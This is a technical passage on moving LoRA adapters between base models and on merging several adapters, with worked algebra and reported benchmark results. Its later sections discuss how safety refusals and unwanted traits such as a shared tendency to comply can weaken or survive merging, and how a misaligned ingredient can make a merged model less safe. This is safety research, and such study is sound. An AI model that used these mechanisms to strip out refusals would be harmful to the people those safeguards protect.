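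An adapter can fail even on a new base that behaves exactly like the old one. Suppose the new base stores the same features in rotated coordinates, so that x′ = Rx, and its next matrix undoes the rotation, so that W₀′ = W₀Rᵀ. Because RᵀR is the identity, W₀′x′ = W₀x, and the two bases give the same output without an adapter. But the old adapter now contributes sBARx instead of sBAx. At rank 1, A is a single row a, so the adapter's strength depends on a·x on the old base and a·Rx on the new one. If a reads only the first coordinate and R moves a feature from the first coordinate to the second, that feature no longer triggers the adapter, but whatever R moves into the first coordinate does. Replacing BA with BARᵀ would restore the original contribution.

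Real updates to a base model start from the old weights and probably disturb the features much less than an arbitrary rotation would, which may be why old adapters often keep some of their effect. An adapter's effect could still change even if the features were identical. For example, if the new base already gives shorter answers than the old one, an adapter that makes answers terse may make them too short.

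### Copying the adapter unchanged

The simplest way to move an adapter is to add it to the new base unchanged, as the 2024 method PortLLM does. To test this, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B further on biomedical papers, then Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news. After each stage, they attached an adapter made for the original model and measured accuracy on MMLU. The adapter did worse on every updated base than on the original, but better than no adapter. It worked best on the last of the four updated versions, so the damage did not simply grow with more training. This is perhaps because news resembles the data in the model's original training.

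In another experiment, they trained the base on OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, and combined the old adapter with the resulting change in the base's weights. The combined update is cD + k(sBA), where D is the change in the base's weights, sBA is the adapter's update, and c and k are adjustable coefficients. With both coefficients set to 1, accuracy was 35.6% on 20News, which involves sorting posts into 20 topics, and 52.4% on MMLU. Tuning c and k raised accuracy to 77.2% on 20News (c = 0.6, k = 1.9) and 73.4% on MMLU (c = 0.3, k = 1.8).

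These figures do not cleanly measure how much performance is lost by copying the adapter unchanged. In the paper's equations, the combined update is added to the new base, which already contains the base's change, D. Setting c to 1 would therefore count D twice, and plain copying would mean c = 0 and k = 1. However, other passages treat simple addition and plain copying as the same thing. The best weights also seem unstable, since the value of c selected in the main experiments with OpenOrca was 0.3 for 20News and 0.7 for MMLU.

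The weight on the old adapter, k, was more consistent. The search gave values between 1.4 and 1.9 across six tasks and three kinds of base update, so the old adapters apparently had to be stronger to work well on a new base. Scaling up an adapter could also strengthen its side effects, as it did with the personality adapters, because k multiplies the adapter's whole update. Xu and colleagues measured only task accuracy, so they would not have seen this.

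Further training on the task removed most of the difference between methods. After the OpenOrca update, adapters trained from scratch averaged 88.8% across the six tasks, copied adapters reached 89.2% after fine-tuning, and the full ReLoRA method reached 89.9%. The full method's main advantage was speed. On MNLI, a language inference dataset, it reached 91% accuracy in 8 hours, while training from scratch took 71 hours. The researchers simulated the base model updates with rank-64 LoRA training, so the changes may have been milder than those in a real release.

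Chen and colleagues trained a personal adapter on Qwen3-4B for each of 19 users to predict which of 15 tags the user would give a film. They then copied the adapters to a real release, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has the same architecture and vocabulary. Mean accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.6%, and accuracy dropped for 18 of the 19 users. The copied adapters gave wrong answers in 23% of the cases they had previously got right.

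The new base scored 44.5% with a general film-tagging adapter that had learned nothing about the individual user. The copied adapters therefore kept about half of the personal models' advantage over that score (7.1 of 14.4 points). This fraction is rough, because the personal models should be compared with a general adapter on the old base.

### Adjusting the weights to the new base

Several methods try to improve on copying by rewriting the adapter's weights for the new base, without any training data. They rely on the singular value decomposition introduced earlier. Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LORA-X*, designed a special adapter for this purpose. Their method has four steps:

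1. Decompose each of the old base's matrices as W = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U are the output directions, the columns of V are the input directions and Σ holds the strengths.
2. Train only changes to the largest strengths, 320 per matrix in the main experiments, and leave the directions alone. The tuned matrix then has no new singular directions, so this adapter cannot create the intruder dimensions that ordinary LoRA often does.
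3. Match matrices in the old and new models by measuring how much their directions overlap.
4. Project the adapter's update ΔW onto the directions of the new matrix, UₙΣₙVₙᵀ, by calculating UₙUₙᵀ ΔW VₙVₙᵀ.

Projection changes the update only if the new matrix is not square or the formula leaves out some of its directions. If the matrix is square and the formula uses all of its directions, UₙUₙᵀ and VₙVₙᵀ are both identity matrices, so projecting ΔW gives the same result as copying it.

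Farhadzadeh and colleagues mainly tested adapters that give an image generator a visual style. They moved an adapter for the BlueFire style from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to a smaller model derived from it, then scored the images for quality and how well they matched the prompt and style. The transferred LoRA-X adapter scored 0.307, slightly above the 0.296 of one trained directly on the smaller model. An ordinary rank-32 LoRA adapter scored 0.247 after the same projection, 22% below the 0.315 of one trained directly.

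LoRA-X's advantage over LoRA depends on the measure. When images from each transferred adapter were compared with those from the directly trained one, the two methods had almost the same similarity score, 0.851 for LoRA-X and 0.847 for LoRA. All of these transfers were between related models, and the researchers' estimate of transfer difficulty was higher for unrelated ones.

A LoRA-X adapter has to be designed for transfer from the beginning, so the method cannot transfer an ordinary adapter that has already been trained. ProLoRA works on ordinary adapters. According to *Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), it splits the adapter into a part within the old base model's main directions and a remainder, then projects both onto the new model. ProLoRA's tests also used image generators.

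Cross-LoRA transfers adapters between language models, including models from different families. It keeps the 320 strongest directions of each weight matrix in the old and new base models. It then finds a linear map P that brings the old output directions, Uₒ, as close as possible to the new ones, Uₙ, by minimising ‖PUₒ − Uₙ‖². It does the same for the input directions, then projects the adapter onto the aligned directions.

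This alignment pairs the strongest direction in one model with the strongest in the other, the second strongest with the second strongest, and so on, without checking whether paired directions represent the same thing. The columns of Uₒ are perpendicular and have length 1, so UₒᵀUₒ is the identity, and P = UₙUₒᵀ gives a perfect fit for any two models.

The results are hard to interpret because the tests left little room for any adapter to help. Xia and colleagues tested four models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. They report average relative gains over the base models of 0.848% for transferred adapters and 0.976% for adapters trained directly on the new model, but the 16 results in their main table average about 0.67% and 1.32%, respectively. In four of the 16 cases, the transferred adapter did not change accuracy.

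The largest gain was on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where Gemma-2-2B improved from 71.4% to 75.2%. In a separate comparison on Llama-3.2-3B, an adapter that was resized but not aligned scored 68.2% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 70.7% for Cross-LoRA. On the easier ARC set, the two methods were almost equal, at 83.2% and 83.3%.

*On the Importance of Trivial Baselines*, an ICML 2026 paper, compares such methods with simply copying the adapter. Between related base models, copying consistently did better than the more elaborate methods, including Cross-LoRA and ProLoRA. How well an adapter transferred depended on how similar the two base models' weights were, which fits the algebra above.

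The same paper reports that skill at multiple-choice questions survived fairly well, while machine translation got much worse, probably because a translation requires many correct tokens in a row. A model that chose each token correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, would complete a 100-token passage without an error only 37% of the time. Traits such as style and refusals also appear in generated text, so multiple-choice scores may overstate how well they survive.

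Unlike Cross-LoRA, *GRAFT* aligns the models directly from how they represent the same text. Dinh and colleagues gave identical text to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its vision-language relative, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, and recorded the inputs to corresponding layers. From about 65,000 tokens, they estimated a matrix T that converts the new model's features into the old model's, so that XₙT ≈ Xₒ, where each row of X holds the features for one token. Replacing A with ATᵀ then gives the old adapter approximately the features it learned from. In the rotation example, this would recover the correct adapter, BARᵀ.

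The evidence for this method is still limited. After further training on ten text tasks, adapters that started from a converted old one averaged 83.3%, compared with 82.2% for adapters that started from random values, but the two groups also differed in rank and in which matrices they modified. The paper doesn't compare conversion with plain copying, so the gain may not come from T. The same old adapter raised accuracy by 1.45 points on labelling a tweet's sentiment but lowered it by 0.95 points on judging whether a proposed label was right.

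A badly adjusted adapter can also be worse than none. Chen and colleagues used LoRASuite, another published mapping, to move an adapter from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini. They wrote their own implementation because the released code did not support these models. Phi-4-mini tagged films with 26.3% accuracy without an adapter and 8.9% with the mapped one, whose updates were unusually large.

### Re-creating the adapter by distillation

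Distillation avoids the problem of incompatible weights. The teacher is the old base with its adapter, and the student is the new base with a new adapter. The developer doesn't need the original training data, but the student is trained on the teacher's outputs only for the prompts chosen for distillation.

Trans-LoRA, introduced in 2024, uses synthetic data to transfer an adapter's behaviour to a new base model. The new base model, without an adapter, writes prompts modelled on a few examples of the task. A separately trained discriminator filters out poor prompts, and the old base model with its adapter answers the rest. The resulting prompt-answer pairs are then used to train a new LoRA adapter on the new base model.

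Jung and Kim (2025), in *TITOK*, drop the discriminator and use the old adapter to decide what the student should learn. The teacher writes both the prompts and the answers. For each token yᵢ in an answer, they then calculate

S(yᵢ) = log P(yᵢ | old base with adapter) − log P(yᵢ | old base alone)

where both probabilities also depend on the prompt and the preceding tokens. If the adapter raises a token's probability from 10% to 80%, the score is log 8, or about 2.1. If it raises the probability from 95% to 96%, the score is about 0.01. The method generates twice as many examples as the original training set contained and keeps the half with the highest average scores. Within those, the student usually trains on only the highest-scoring 70% of tokens.

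Jung and Kim moved adapters from Mistral 7B to Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Llama scored 46.9% on its own, 47.3% with Trans-LoRA and 48.4% with TiTok. In a smaller experiment, training on the top 20% of tokens by score gave 48.2%, a random 20% gave 47.6%, and the bottom 20% gave 46.8%, about the same as no training. The gains are small, but their order suggests that higher-scoring tokens carry more of the adapter's effect. The main comparison omits the teachers' scores, so it can't be used to calculate the retained fraction.

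A high score means only that the adapter made a token much more likely, not that the token is useful for the task. If the homework team's adapter had learned to begin every answer with "Sure", that word would score highly and the student would train on it. TiTok might therefore pass on unwanted behaviour efficiently, though Jung and Kim didn't test this.

Jung and Kim's writing tests come closer to measuring style. In one, the model writes news headlines, which are scored by their overlap (ROUGE) with the headlines people wrote. Moving the adapter from Mistral 7B to Llama 3.1 8B raised the score from 0.125 to 0.139. When Llama 2 was the teacher, the student did better on headlines when trained on more of the tokens, but better on reasoning tasks when trained on fewer. Jung and Kim suggest that even a weak teacher provides useful cues about wording and style throughout its text.

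The prompts don't have to come from the task itself. In an experiment with Mistral 7B as both teacher and student, training on data about scholarly titles raised the headline score from 0.117 to 0.133. That was about a third of the gain from synthetic headline data, which raised the score to 0.161.

*Heirloom* applies distillation to the film-tagging adapters when a phone's base model changes. The old model reads a film description and gives a probability for each of the 15 tags. The phone saves these probabilities, unloads the old model and trains a new adapter to match them, starting from a general adapter for the new base. Only 15 numbers per film pass from the old model to the new one, so the models can have different vocabularies and the phone doesn't need enough memory to run both at once.

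The table shows mean accuracy for the 19 users. "Own films" are descriptions of films from the user's history, without the tags, and "public films" are ones from other people's histories.

| Base-model change | Old personal model | New base, general adapter | Student, own films | Student, public films | Student of a general teacher, own films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | 54.3% | 38.9% | 56.2% | 53.8% | 43.7% |
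| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | 58.9% | 46.7% | 59.5% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | 57.0% | 43.3% | 56.7% | 55.1% | 43.0% |

The last column is a control. Its students had the same prompts and training method as the students trained on the user's own films, but their teacher had only a general adapter. They did far worse, so the improvement came mostly from what the personal adapters had learned.

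The results for public films show that a user's preferences can pass to another model through prompts that contain nothing about the user. The students trained on the user's own films did slightly better, partly because the old adapters had trained on the same films and often reproduced the user's tags. Trans-LoRA's method of choosing prompts changed accuracy by only 0 to 0.6 points here compared with unfiltered prompts written by the new base.

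Students trained only on the teacher's top choice were 1.8 to 3.3 points less accurate than students trained on its probabilities, which carried more information. The students also kept many of the teacher's mistakes. New adapters trained on the user's actual tags corrected more of these mistakes, because the tags showed where the old model had been wrong. A student that copies its teacher closely therefore keeps useful behaviour but can also keep unwanted behaviour.

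For headline writing, the students learned from the teacher's text instead of its probabilities. Chen and colleagues trained them on up to 512 articles per user and report that the students recovered 78% of the personalisation gain on the smaller Qwen models and 117% on the larger ones. These figures are close to retained fractions, but they measure both models' gains over a general adapter on the new base, so a low score for that adapter would make the old model's advantage look larger than it was. The sample also included only ten users.

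### Behaviours that the transfer tests left out

None of these studies measured whether a refusal shift or a shortcut survived the move to another base model. Most of their measures test whether an answer is correct, though some depend on style or personal preferences.

| Study | What the main tests measured |
|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks |
| Xia and colleagues | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions |
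| Dinh and colleagues | Accuracy and a related classification score |
| *On the Importance of Trivial Baselines* | Multiple-choice skill and translation |
| Farhadzadeh and colleagues | Quality, style and variety of generated images |
| Jung and Kim | Reasoning and knowledge, and overlap with human-written headlines and titles |
| Chen and colleagues | Agreement with users' own tags, ratings and headlines |

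Accuracy tests are a poor substitute for the missing measurements. Like the GSM8K adapter described at the start, an old adapter could score well on a new base and still make the model less safe.

A loss of accuracy does not show that the unwanted traits have gone. Traits seem to depend more than skills on the constant push that Gröger and colleagues studied. If that push also survives changes to the base model better than the rest of the update does, an adapter that has become useless for maths could still change the model's tone or its refusals.

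## How merging combines several adapters

The transfer studies moved one adapter at a time, but people often want several in the same model. The homework team might merge one adapter for maths, one for essay feedback and one for a friendlier tone. Each adapter then has to work alongside weight changes that weren't there when it was trained.

In all the studies in this section, each source model was a base model with one LoRA adapter, and the receiving model combined several of those adapters. Almost all of the studies measured skill at tasks, so they provide only indirect evidence about traits.

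### Adding the updates

Merging usually adds a weighted sum of the adapters' updates to the base model:

W = W₀ + c₁B₁A₁ + c₂B₂A₂ + … + cₙBₙAₙ

Here each B already includes its adapter's scaling factor α/r, and the person doing the merge chooses each coefficient c. Coefficients of 1 add every adapter's update at full strength, coefficients of 1/n average the updates, and a negative coefficient subtracts an update.

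Averaging adapters weakens what is unique to each one and keeps what they all share. Suppose each adapter's update is the sum of a common part D and an individual part Uᵢ that carries the adapter's own skill. The average of ten updates is D + (U₁ + … + U₁₀)/10, so each individual part drops to a tenth of its strength while D is unchanged. A plain sum keeps the individual parts at full strength but multiplies D by ten.

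The personality adapters that all acquired the same extra direction in their second stage of training shared a part of this kind. If many fine-tuning datasets contain no refusals, their adapters could also share a tendency to comply, and that tendency could survive averaging better than any of the skills. This is an inference from the algebra, not a measured result.

### Averaging or stacking the factors

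Some merges average the A matrices and the B matrices separately, then multiply the two averages. This is a different operation. For two rank-1 adapters, b₁a₁ and b₂a₂, it gives

½(b₁ + b₂) × ½(a₁ + a₂) = ¼b₁a₁ + ¼b₂a₂ + ¼b₁a₂ + ¼b₂a₁

Averaging the two adapters' updates gives ½b₁a₁ + ½b₂a₂. Averaging their factors and then multiplying them leaves each original update at a quarter of its strength and adds two cross terms, b₁a₂ and b₂a₁, that belong to neither adapter. If a₂ detects requests for poems and b₁ pushes the model towards writing equations, b₁a₂ pushes it towards equations when someone asks for a poem.

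*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad et al., 2026) gives the general formula for two adapters with weights λ and 1 − λ. The original updates have coefficients λ² and (1 − λ)², and each cross term has the coefficient λ(1 − λ). With n equally weighted adapters, each original update keeps only 1/n² of its strength.

The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of sign in the stored factors. Reversing the signs of both b and a leaves the update ba unchanged, but averaging an adapter's factors with those of its sign-reversed copy gives zero.

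The problem disappears if the adapters share the same A, because ½(b₁ + b₂)a is exactly the average of b₁a and b₂a. This may explain a puzzling result in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which trained a separate adapter to memorise each of 15 scientific papers, then merged three at a time to answer questions. Averaging the factors worked about as well as averaging the updates themselves. This would happen if the adapters started from the same random A and training changed it little, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

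Stacking the factors avoids cross terms altogether. It places the B matrices side by side and the A matrices on top of each other:

[B₁ B₂] × [A₁ ; A₂] = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

Concatenating the adapters' A matrices and B matrices gives a single adapter whose product BA is the exact sum of the original updates. The ranks add, so two rank-16 adapters become one rank-32 adapter. Multiplying each B by a coefficient before concatenating gives any weighted sum.

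When Back and colleagues stacked three adapters without scaling them, answer quality collapsed. Dividing every factor by √3, which turns the sum into an average, recovered most of the loss, so the main problem was the strength of the combined update rather than its higher rank.

### Task arithmetic, TIES and DARE

Ilharco and colleagues introduced task arithmetic in 2022. It subtracts the base weights from each fine-tuned model's weights, multiplies the differences by a coefficient and adds the results to the base. For a LoRA adapter the difference is BA, so task arithmetic is the weighted sum above, usually with the same coefficient for every adapter.

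TIES tries to reduce interference by treating each weight separately:

1. **Trim.** In each update, keep the largest changes, for example the top half, and set the rest to zero.
2. **Choose signs.** For each weight, add up the positive changes and the negative changes separately, and choose the sign with the larger total.
3. **Merge.** Average only the changes that have the chosen sign.

Suppose three adapters change a weight by +0.09, −0.05 and −0.03, and trimming removes none of these changes. The positive total of 0.09 exceeds the negative total of 0.08, so TIES changes the weight by +0.09. A plain average would change it by only +0.003.

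DARE randomly sets each change to zero with probability p, then divides the remaining changes by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, a change of 0.02 becomes zero nine times in ten and 0.2 the other time, so its average is still 0.02. At this p, two adapters overlap on only 1% of the weights that both originally changed. The thinned updates can then be combined by averaging or by TIES.

These rules should treat a trait that depends on a few large weight changes differently from a skill spread over many small ones. None of the studies here tested this, so the following predictions come only from the algorithms:

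- **Task arithmetic** should weaken both equally.
- **TIES** should favour the concentrated trait. If one of ten adapters changes a weight by 0.09 and trimming removes the other nine changes, TIES keeps the full 0.09, while an average leaves 0.009.
- **DARE** should make the trait unpredictable. With p = 0.5, a trait that depends equally on four weights has a 1 in 16 chance of vanishing and the same chance of doubling. A skill spread equally over 10,000 weights would almost always keep between 97% and 103% of its strength.

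However, a trait that occupies a single direction can still be spread across many weights. A rank-1 update can change every weight in a 4096 by 4096 matrix by the same tiny amount, and TIES might then trim it as severely as it trims a skill. The rank-1 behaviours described earlier therefore may not survive TIES well.

### Methods built for LoRA

TIES and DARE ignore the fact that a LoRA update is a sum of a few rank-1 pieces. LoRA-LEGO uses these pieces to align adapters before combining them. As *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging* describes it, the method has four steps:

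1. Split every adapter into rank-1 pieces, each consisting of a row of A and the matching column of B.
2. Sort the pieces into k groups of similar ones with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the group with the nearest average.
3. Average the pieces in each group and rescale the result, since averaging shrinks it.
4. Assemble the k averages into a new adapter of rank k.

Step 3 averages factors, which normally creates cross terms, but these should do little harm here because the pieces in a group are similar. A trait carried by a piece unlike all the others could end up in its own group and keep its full strength, although this too is an inference.

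Other methods try to stop the adapters from interfering with each other. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) describes *Orthogonal Monte Carlo Dropout*, which randomly assigns each number in a layer's output to at most one adapter. With two adapters and equal shares, each number is equally likely to go to either adapter, and the method doubles the chosen adapter's contribution to compensate for the numbers it can't change. This makes the vectors the two adapters add exactly perpendicular, but the next layer combines all the numbers, so the adapters can still interfere there.

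*LoRI* (2025) prepares for merging during training instead, with a design that makes the updates of different adapters nearly perpendicular from the start.

Reducing the overlap between adapters may not help much in practice. Aharon and colleagues tested a merging method that does this with orthogonal projection. With four public adapters, it was only about two points better than plain addition.

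### Why behaviour does not fall in proportion to weight

Halving an adapter's coefficient halves its weight update, but not necessarily its effect on behaviour. An exponential function turns the scores from the model's final layer into probabilities, so changing the scores in equal steps doesn't change the probabilities in equal steps.

In an invented example, a trait appears in 5% of the base model's replies and 90% of the replies at full adapter strength. Assume that the log-odds of the trait, log(p/(1 − p)), change linearly with the coefficient c. The log-odds are −2.94 for the base and 2.20 at full strength, so

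log-odds = −2.94 + 5.14c

At half strength the log-odds are −0.37, which corresponds to a rate of 41%.

| Adapter strength | Rate of the trait | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 |
| ¼ | 16% | 0.13 |
| ½ | 41% | 0.42 |
| ¾ | 71% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 90% | 1 |

A quarter of the weight therefore preserves only about an eighth of the trait. The retained fraction can also be larger than the weight. If the rate rose from 40% in the base to 99.9% at full strength, half strength would give 96%, a retained fraction of 0.94. Averaging the adapter with one other would then hardly reduce the trait.

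Real models need not follow this rule either. When an adapter changes two consecutive layers, part of its effect comes from the product of the two changes. That part is proportional to c², so it falls to a quarter at half strength. The effect also depends on the direction of the update. *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging* proves that two updates of equal size can change the loss on a set of tasks by very different amounts if the tasks are much more sensitive to some directions than to others.

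For example, Zangooei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to judge whether a reply met a criterion, such as being free of made-up facts. For each of six criteria, they trained one adapter on single replies and another on pairs of replies, then tested both on single replies. They merged the two adapters' updates at three different weights, using DARE to drop a tenth of the changes.

| Weight on the single-reply adapter | Mean score over six criteria |
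|---|---|
| 0 (pair adapter only) | 75.9 |
| 0.25 | 81.3 |
| 0.5 | 83.4 |
| 0.75 | 86.6 |
| 1 (single-reply adapter only) | 87.9 |

The first quarter of the weight brought 45% of the total improvement, but there were large differences behind the average. For detecting made-up facts, the single-reply adapter scored 94.9 and the pair adapter 90.8, while the best merged model scored 90.9, losing almost all of the single-reply adapter's advantage.

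Zangooei and colleagues also explain why training one adapter on both datasets can beat merging. Suppose the single-reply loss is lowest when some weight changes by 1, and the pair loss is lowest when that weight does not change. If the single-reply loss rises nine times as steeply away from its minimum, equal joint training settles on a change of 0.9. An equal merge averages the two changes to 0.5, regardless of how much each task depends on that weight. Joint training averaged 90.4 in their tests, although they built their pairs from the single-reply data. Earlier work on the judge model Prometheus 2 used separately collected datasets and found merging better.

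### How much skill merging loses

Aharon and colleagues merged four public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained for maths, code, general language tasks and medicine. They tested the merged models on maths with GSM8K and the harder MATH-500, and on programming with HumanEval. MagMax, one of the merging methods they compared, keeps the largest change any adapter makes to each weight.

| Method | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
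|---|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 70.7% | 62.8% | 15.4% |
| Plain sum | 60.3% | 44.5% | 14.2% |
| Task arithmetic, coefficient 0.5 | 70.5% | 56.1% | 17.0% |
| TIES, half the changes kept | 71.2% | 54.3% | 17.2% |
| DARE, half the changes kept | 62.2% | 45.7% | 14.4% |
| MagMax | 68.5% | 52.4% | 16.8% |

The standard errors are about 1.3 points for GSM8K, 3.9 for HumanEval and 1.6 for MATH-500, so the differences on MATH-500 mean little. DARE did about as badly as the plain sum, probably because its rescaling keeps the combined update at full average strength. Task arithmetic and TIES may succeed largely because they weaken the update.

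The loss on HumanEval also grew faster than the coefficient. Task arithmetic lost 3.0 points at a coefficient of 0.3, 6.7 at 0.5 and 18.3 at 1, where it equals the plain sum. Halving the coefficient from 1 to 0.5 reduced the loss to a little over a third, although the large standard errors make this fraction rough.

Much of the loss on GSM8K came from the individual adapters rather than from interference between them. On their own, the maths adapter lowered the score by 4.7 points and the general adapter by 5.3, while the medical adapter raised it by 1.6 and the code adapter had no clear effect. These changes add up to a loss of 8.4 points, compared with 10.4 for the merged model. On Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a maths adapter raised the score by 2.9 points and a general one lowered it by 13.3, but adding both adapters lowered it by only 5.1. Without scores for the separate adapters, a merge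 can look more destructive than it is. Including an adapter for the wrong base model can also make merging look more destructive, and in a controlled comparison this added 12.4 points to the loss on GSM8K.

Each adapter contributes less to an average as more adapters are added. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, collected 958 public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and tested merges on 62 tasks. The base model averaged 46.7%, and an adapter trained on 100 examples of the task being tested averaged 65.7%.

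| Merge by simple averaging | Without the task's own adapter | With the task's own adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 30 adapters | 49.6% | 53.6% |
| All adapters | 49.5% | 49.6% |

In the smaller merge, the task's own adapter had about a thirtieth of the weight but contributed 4.0 points, about a fifth of the 19 points it added when used alone. In the merge of nearly a thousand adapters, it contributed almost nothing.

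Tuning the coefficients on the 100 examples raised the average to 67.5%, slightly above that of the task's own adapter. But replacing the public adapters with random numbers of similar size gave 67.2%, so most of this gain probably didn't come from what the public adapters had learned.

Back and colleagues merged far fewer adapters, using TIES to combine between one and five of their document adapters. They always included the ones needed for the questions, but the answers still got worse with each adapter they added. Merging did help when they didn't know which adapter held the answer. On QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long articles, Llama-3.1-8B scored 37.8% with the single adapter that a search tool selected and 42.4% with the top three merged.

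The losses are also uneven across tasks. *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging* combined six adapters for LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. With task arithmetic, the merged model's scores averaged 66.6% of the separate adapters' scores, with 81.6% on science questions and 43.6% on ImageNet. TIES raised the average to 73.8%, and the paper's own method, TARA, raised it to 76.0%. These percentages don't subtract what the base model could already do, so they are not retained fractions.

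The way people train adapters also affects how much accuracy merging loses. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) trained LoRA adapters on eight image-classification tasks for between 8 and 2,048 steps. Longer training eventually made the merged models less accurate, but this decline was much smaller at higher ranks.

*LoRA on the Go* (2025) presents a method that chooses up to 20 adapters for each input and weights them by relevance, so unrelated adapters get weights close to zero. Performance stayed stable, and the paper concludes that destructive interference was not a dominant effect. That conclusion doesn't extend to a permanent merge, which uses the same coefficients for every input.

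Interference can also bring out behaviour instead of weakening it. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that merging can make hidden reasoning leak into a model's output and attributes this to conflicts in the final layers. A merged model can therefore show behaviour that none of its adapters showed on its own.

### Grouping similar adapters

If one large merge loses too much, a developer can make several smaller ones. In *Data-Driven Clustering and Merging of Adapters for On-Device Large Language Models*, Bohdal, Ceritli and colleagues (2026) did this with 40 adapters for five kinds of writing task in eight languages, aiming to store only five merged adapters on a phone.

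The D²C method starts with random groups of adapters. It picks an adapter, uses TIES to merge the adapter's current group, and measures the loss on ten examples of that adapter's task. It then moves the adapter to another randomly chosen group, merges that group and measures the loss again. If the loss hasn't fallen, the adapter goes back to its previous group. The method repeats this 200 times.

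| Arrangement | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | StableLM 2 1.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 14.7% | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| Five random groups | 21.5% | 22.5% | 15.2% |
| Five groups by k-means on the weights | 20.4% | 21.9% | 15.5% |
| Five groups by D²C | 26.0% | 24.6% | 17.3% |
| 40 separate adapters | 32.9% | 31.7% | 29.0% |

Merging all 40 adapters into one gave 18.7% on Llama. This single merge retained 0.22 of the separate adapters' skill, compared with 0.37 for random groups and 0.62 for D²C. Merging in smaller groups therefore helped even when the groups were random, and choosing them well helped further. The benefit was weaker on the other models. On StableLM, D²C retained 0.48 of the skill, compared with 0.39 for random groups.

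Grouping adapters by weight similarity, using K-means on their A and B matrices, did no better than chance on Llama and Qwen, perhaps because many different pairs of matrices can produce the same update. D²C mostly grouped adapters by task, for example putting summarisation adapters for several languages together. When Bohdal and colleagues chose the groups themselves, grouping by task improved the scores but grouping by language did not.

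Liu and colleagues also found that only close similarity is useful. When they replaced the public adapters with ones they had trained on their own 62 tasks, merging with tuned coefficients worked better. As they excluded more of the most helpful adapters, up to the top 20, this advantage shrank until the remaining adapters did about as well as random numbers.

Grouping adapters by task could strengthen unwanted traits along with skills. Adapters for the same task are often trained on similar data, which may have the same answer length, tone and lack of refusals. Averaging preserves what the adapters share, so these traits could remain in a merge of summarisation adapters even if they would fade in a more varied merge.

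## Which behaviours survive merging

Most of the evidence on how traits survive merging, unlike the skill tests above, comes from models in which all the weights were fine-tuned. Among the studies below, only Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE, two methods for restoring refusals, used adapters. The algebra is the same for adapters and full fine-tuning, because both add an update ΔW to the starting weights, but in full fine-tuning that update can have any rank.

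### Refusals in merged models

Hammoud and colleagues showed in a 2024 paper subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result less safe. They also used safety data to choose better merging weights.

The log-odds rule from the previous section shows how one unsafe ingredient could make a merged model less safe. Suppose a base model and two models fine-tuned from it refuse 95% of harmful requests, while a third fine-tuned model refuses 5%. If log-odds change in proportion to weight, an equal merge of the three fine-tuned models refuses 73%, so compliance rises from the base model's 5% to 27%.

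In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) cite that warning but describe a merge in which refusals survived. They fully fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, Google's small instruction-tuned model. One copy learned to refuse jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training) from about 262,000 examples. The other learned to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale from about 9,000 examples. They then merged the two copies in equal proportions using four methods. One was SLERP, which moves along an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line.

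| Model | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts refused | Harm graded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Refusal copy | 88.0% | 26.2% | 0.8% |
| Grading copy | 0.8% | 0% | 77.0% |
| Merged by averaging | 81.1% | 19.0% | 12.7% |
| Merged by SLERP | 81.2% | 19.5% | 12.9% |
| Merged by TIES | 82.2% | 25.7% | 0.6% |
| Merged by DARE and TIES | 85.3% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

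The retained fraction for refusing jailbreaks was between 0.88 and 0.95, even though the refusal copy had only half the weight. The log-odds rule predicts a refusal rate of 63% at half strength, so the refusals survived better than predicted. The retained fraction for unwanted refusals of harmless prompts was 0.62 under averaging and about 1 under the two methods that used TIES. For harm grading, it was 0.16 at best and almost zero with TIES.

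Choudhary and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the updates. In every layer, the refusal update was four to five times as large as the grading update. The two updates were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they didn't simply cancel. TIES favours large changes, and it kept the refusal update's sign in 73.5% of the sign conflicts.

To test this explanation, they retrained the refusal copy on only 9,000 examples. It then refused 77.0% of jailbreaks, and the averaged model refused 58.8%, a retained fraction of 0.62. Grading still didn't recover under averaging or TIES alone, but with DARE and TIES combined, grading accuracy rose to 20.0% and jailbreak refusals fell to 29.2%, almost the starting level. Size therefore matters, but it doesn't explain the whole result. The retrained copy also refused less often before merging, so the test didn't change size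 alone.

Grading may have collapsed partly because merging disrupted the answer format. Guessing among four grades would be right about 25% of the time, yet the starting model scored 0.3%, presumably because it rarely answered with a grade. A merged model that recognised harm but replied with a refusal would score just as badly. The table therefore shows that the grading behaviour disappeared, but the ability to recognise harm may have survived.

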